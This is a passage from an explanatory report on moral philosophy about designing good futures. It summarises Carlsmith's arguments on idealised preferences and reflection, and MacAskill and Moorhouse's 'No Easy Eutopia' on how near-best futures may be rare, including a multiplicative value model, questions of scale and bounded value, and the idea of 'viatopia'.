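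The machine would judge Franklin's horror by predicting what he would think after years of reading and living among us. If he would come to accept women senators but never factory farms, it would treat only his objection to factory farms as serious. It would also have left Stephen's family alone, since even the genie admitted that people would not have wanted its plan.

Carlsmith objects that there may be no single answer to what someone would want after learning more. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of tiny mirror-like machines passing light between them. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal and thinks this world probably isn't conscious. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.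 Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he would also agree after thorough brainwashing, so his agreement wouldn't show whether he had learned something or been brainwashed.

Different processes could also lead to different values. Someone who reads the Stoics before meeting a group of libertarians may end up with different values than if he had met the libertarians first, even if he eventually learns all the same facts. Carlsmith suspects that these differences might persist no matter how much a person learned.

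In one of his examples, Francene would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. Her preferences are circular, so she has to give one up, but consistency alone doesn't determine which.

| Preference she drops | Her new order |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
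| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each order is consistent and puts a different city first. Carlsmith supposes that Francene would choose the first order on reflection, but a machine that only made her preferences consistent could send her to any of the three cities.

The machine could ask people which process they trust, but they may disagree about that too, or trust a bad one. It could ask which process they would choose after going through a better one, but then it would have to decide which process is better. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Even if he had ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, he would still wonder why he shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

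Carlsmith still sees some value in thinking longer. Many different processes of reflection may lead to many of the same conclusions, and few of anyone's idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A designer could act on the shared conclusions, for example by preventing torture, and leave the puppies and the mirrors until later. One of his readers suggested improving people's thinking in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next, which would at least avoid handing everything to galaxy Joe at once. But small steps can still lead somewhere the people at the start would have hated, and Carlsmith thinks that in the end people have to decide for themselves which of their possible selves to trust.

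### Futures that seem good and miss most of the value

A world could pass all five tests and still be far worse than it might have been. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They compare reaching the best kind of future to sailing to an island, and ask how large a target the island is.

They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for a value of 1. A eutopia, in their stricter sense, scores above 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future scores above 0.5. They score other futures by comparing them with gambles. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction.

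MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and able to choose among many cultures. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most readers would presumably rate it highly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse list ways in which it might have lost most of the value available. Its people might use one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with flourishing lives. They might keep conscious digital beings as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. Rich and varied human lives might waste resources if pleasure is all that matters, but a civilisation of blissful machines might be nearly worthless if it isn't, so no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

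In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others scores only about 0.48.

The result depends heavily on how low the factors can fall. If each lay between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be about 0.59, more than half the maximum. The factors may also rise together, since a society that cares enough about freedom to protect it may protect diversity too. The model is most worrying when people overlook something completely, as the designer did when he forgot Stephen's family.

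Much of the rest of the argument concerns scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This view also implies that a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this seems fanatical, and add that judging a gamble to be better doesn't oblige anyone to take it.

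They therefore consider views on which value has an upper limit. On some of these views, a future must still be nearly perfect to be mostly great. If good things count only up to a limit, and bad things count separately, a vast civilisation that reaches the limit can't add more good to offset its remaining suffering. On one version, using as little as one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bad ends would keep it from being mostly great. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is much easier to satisfy, but they think it has serious problems.

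MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even the inhabitants of a misjudged utopia might not notice what was wrong with it. They are responding to an objection many people would raise, that what matters is letting people live as they want, and that a hundred billion happy people have done well enough. The inhabitants would surely refuse to trade their world for a 50% chance of something better and a 50% chance of extinction. Their refusal is strong evidence about what is good for them, but it doesn't reflect the interests of people who might have existed, or of digital beings whose owners speak for them.

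By this report's definition, a common-sense utopia isn't misjudged if all it lacks is extra galaxies that its inhabitants don't want. It is misjudged if it keeps conscious digital beings as property, because they are inhabitants too. The reversal test could help expose this, since the owners would have to explain why the present number of beings with rights is exactly right. The other tests would miss it if nobody asked the digital beings.

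The essay considers how good the future would be if nobody made a serious effort to aim at the best one. In a companion essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people might make that effort, or whether those who cared most might trade with everyone else to get much of what they wanted.

Even if few possible futures are near-best, people may not be able to do much now to reach one. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against the whole approach. He proposes that people aim for "viatopia", a temporary state of society from which they could guide themselves towards a near-best future, rather than choose a detailed picture of the best future and aim at that. Forethought published his essay of that name in January 2026. A viatopia would need to keep its options open for a long time, but every year of waiting would delay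 cures and freedoms that nearly everyone already wants.
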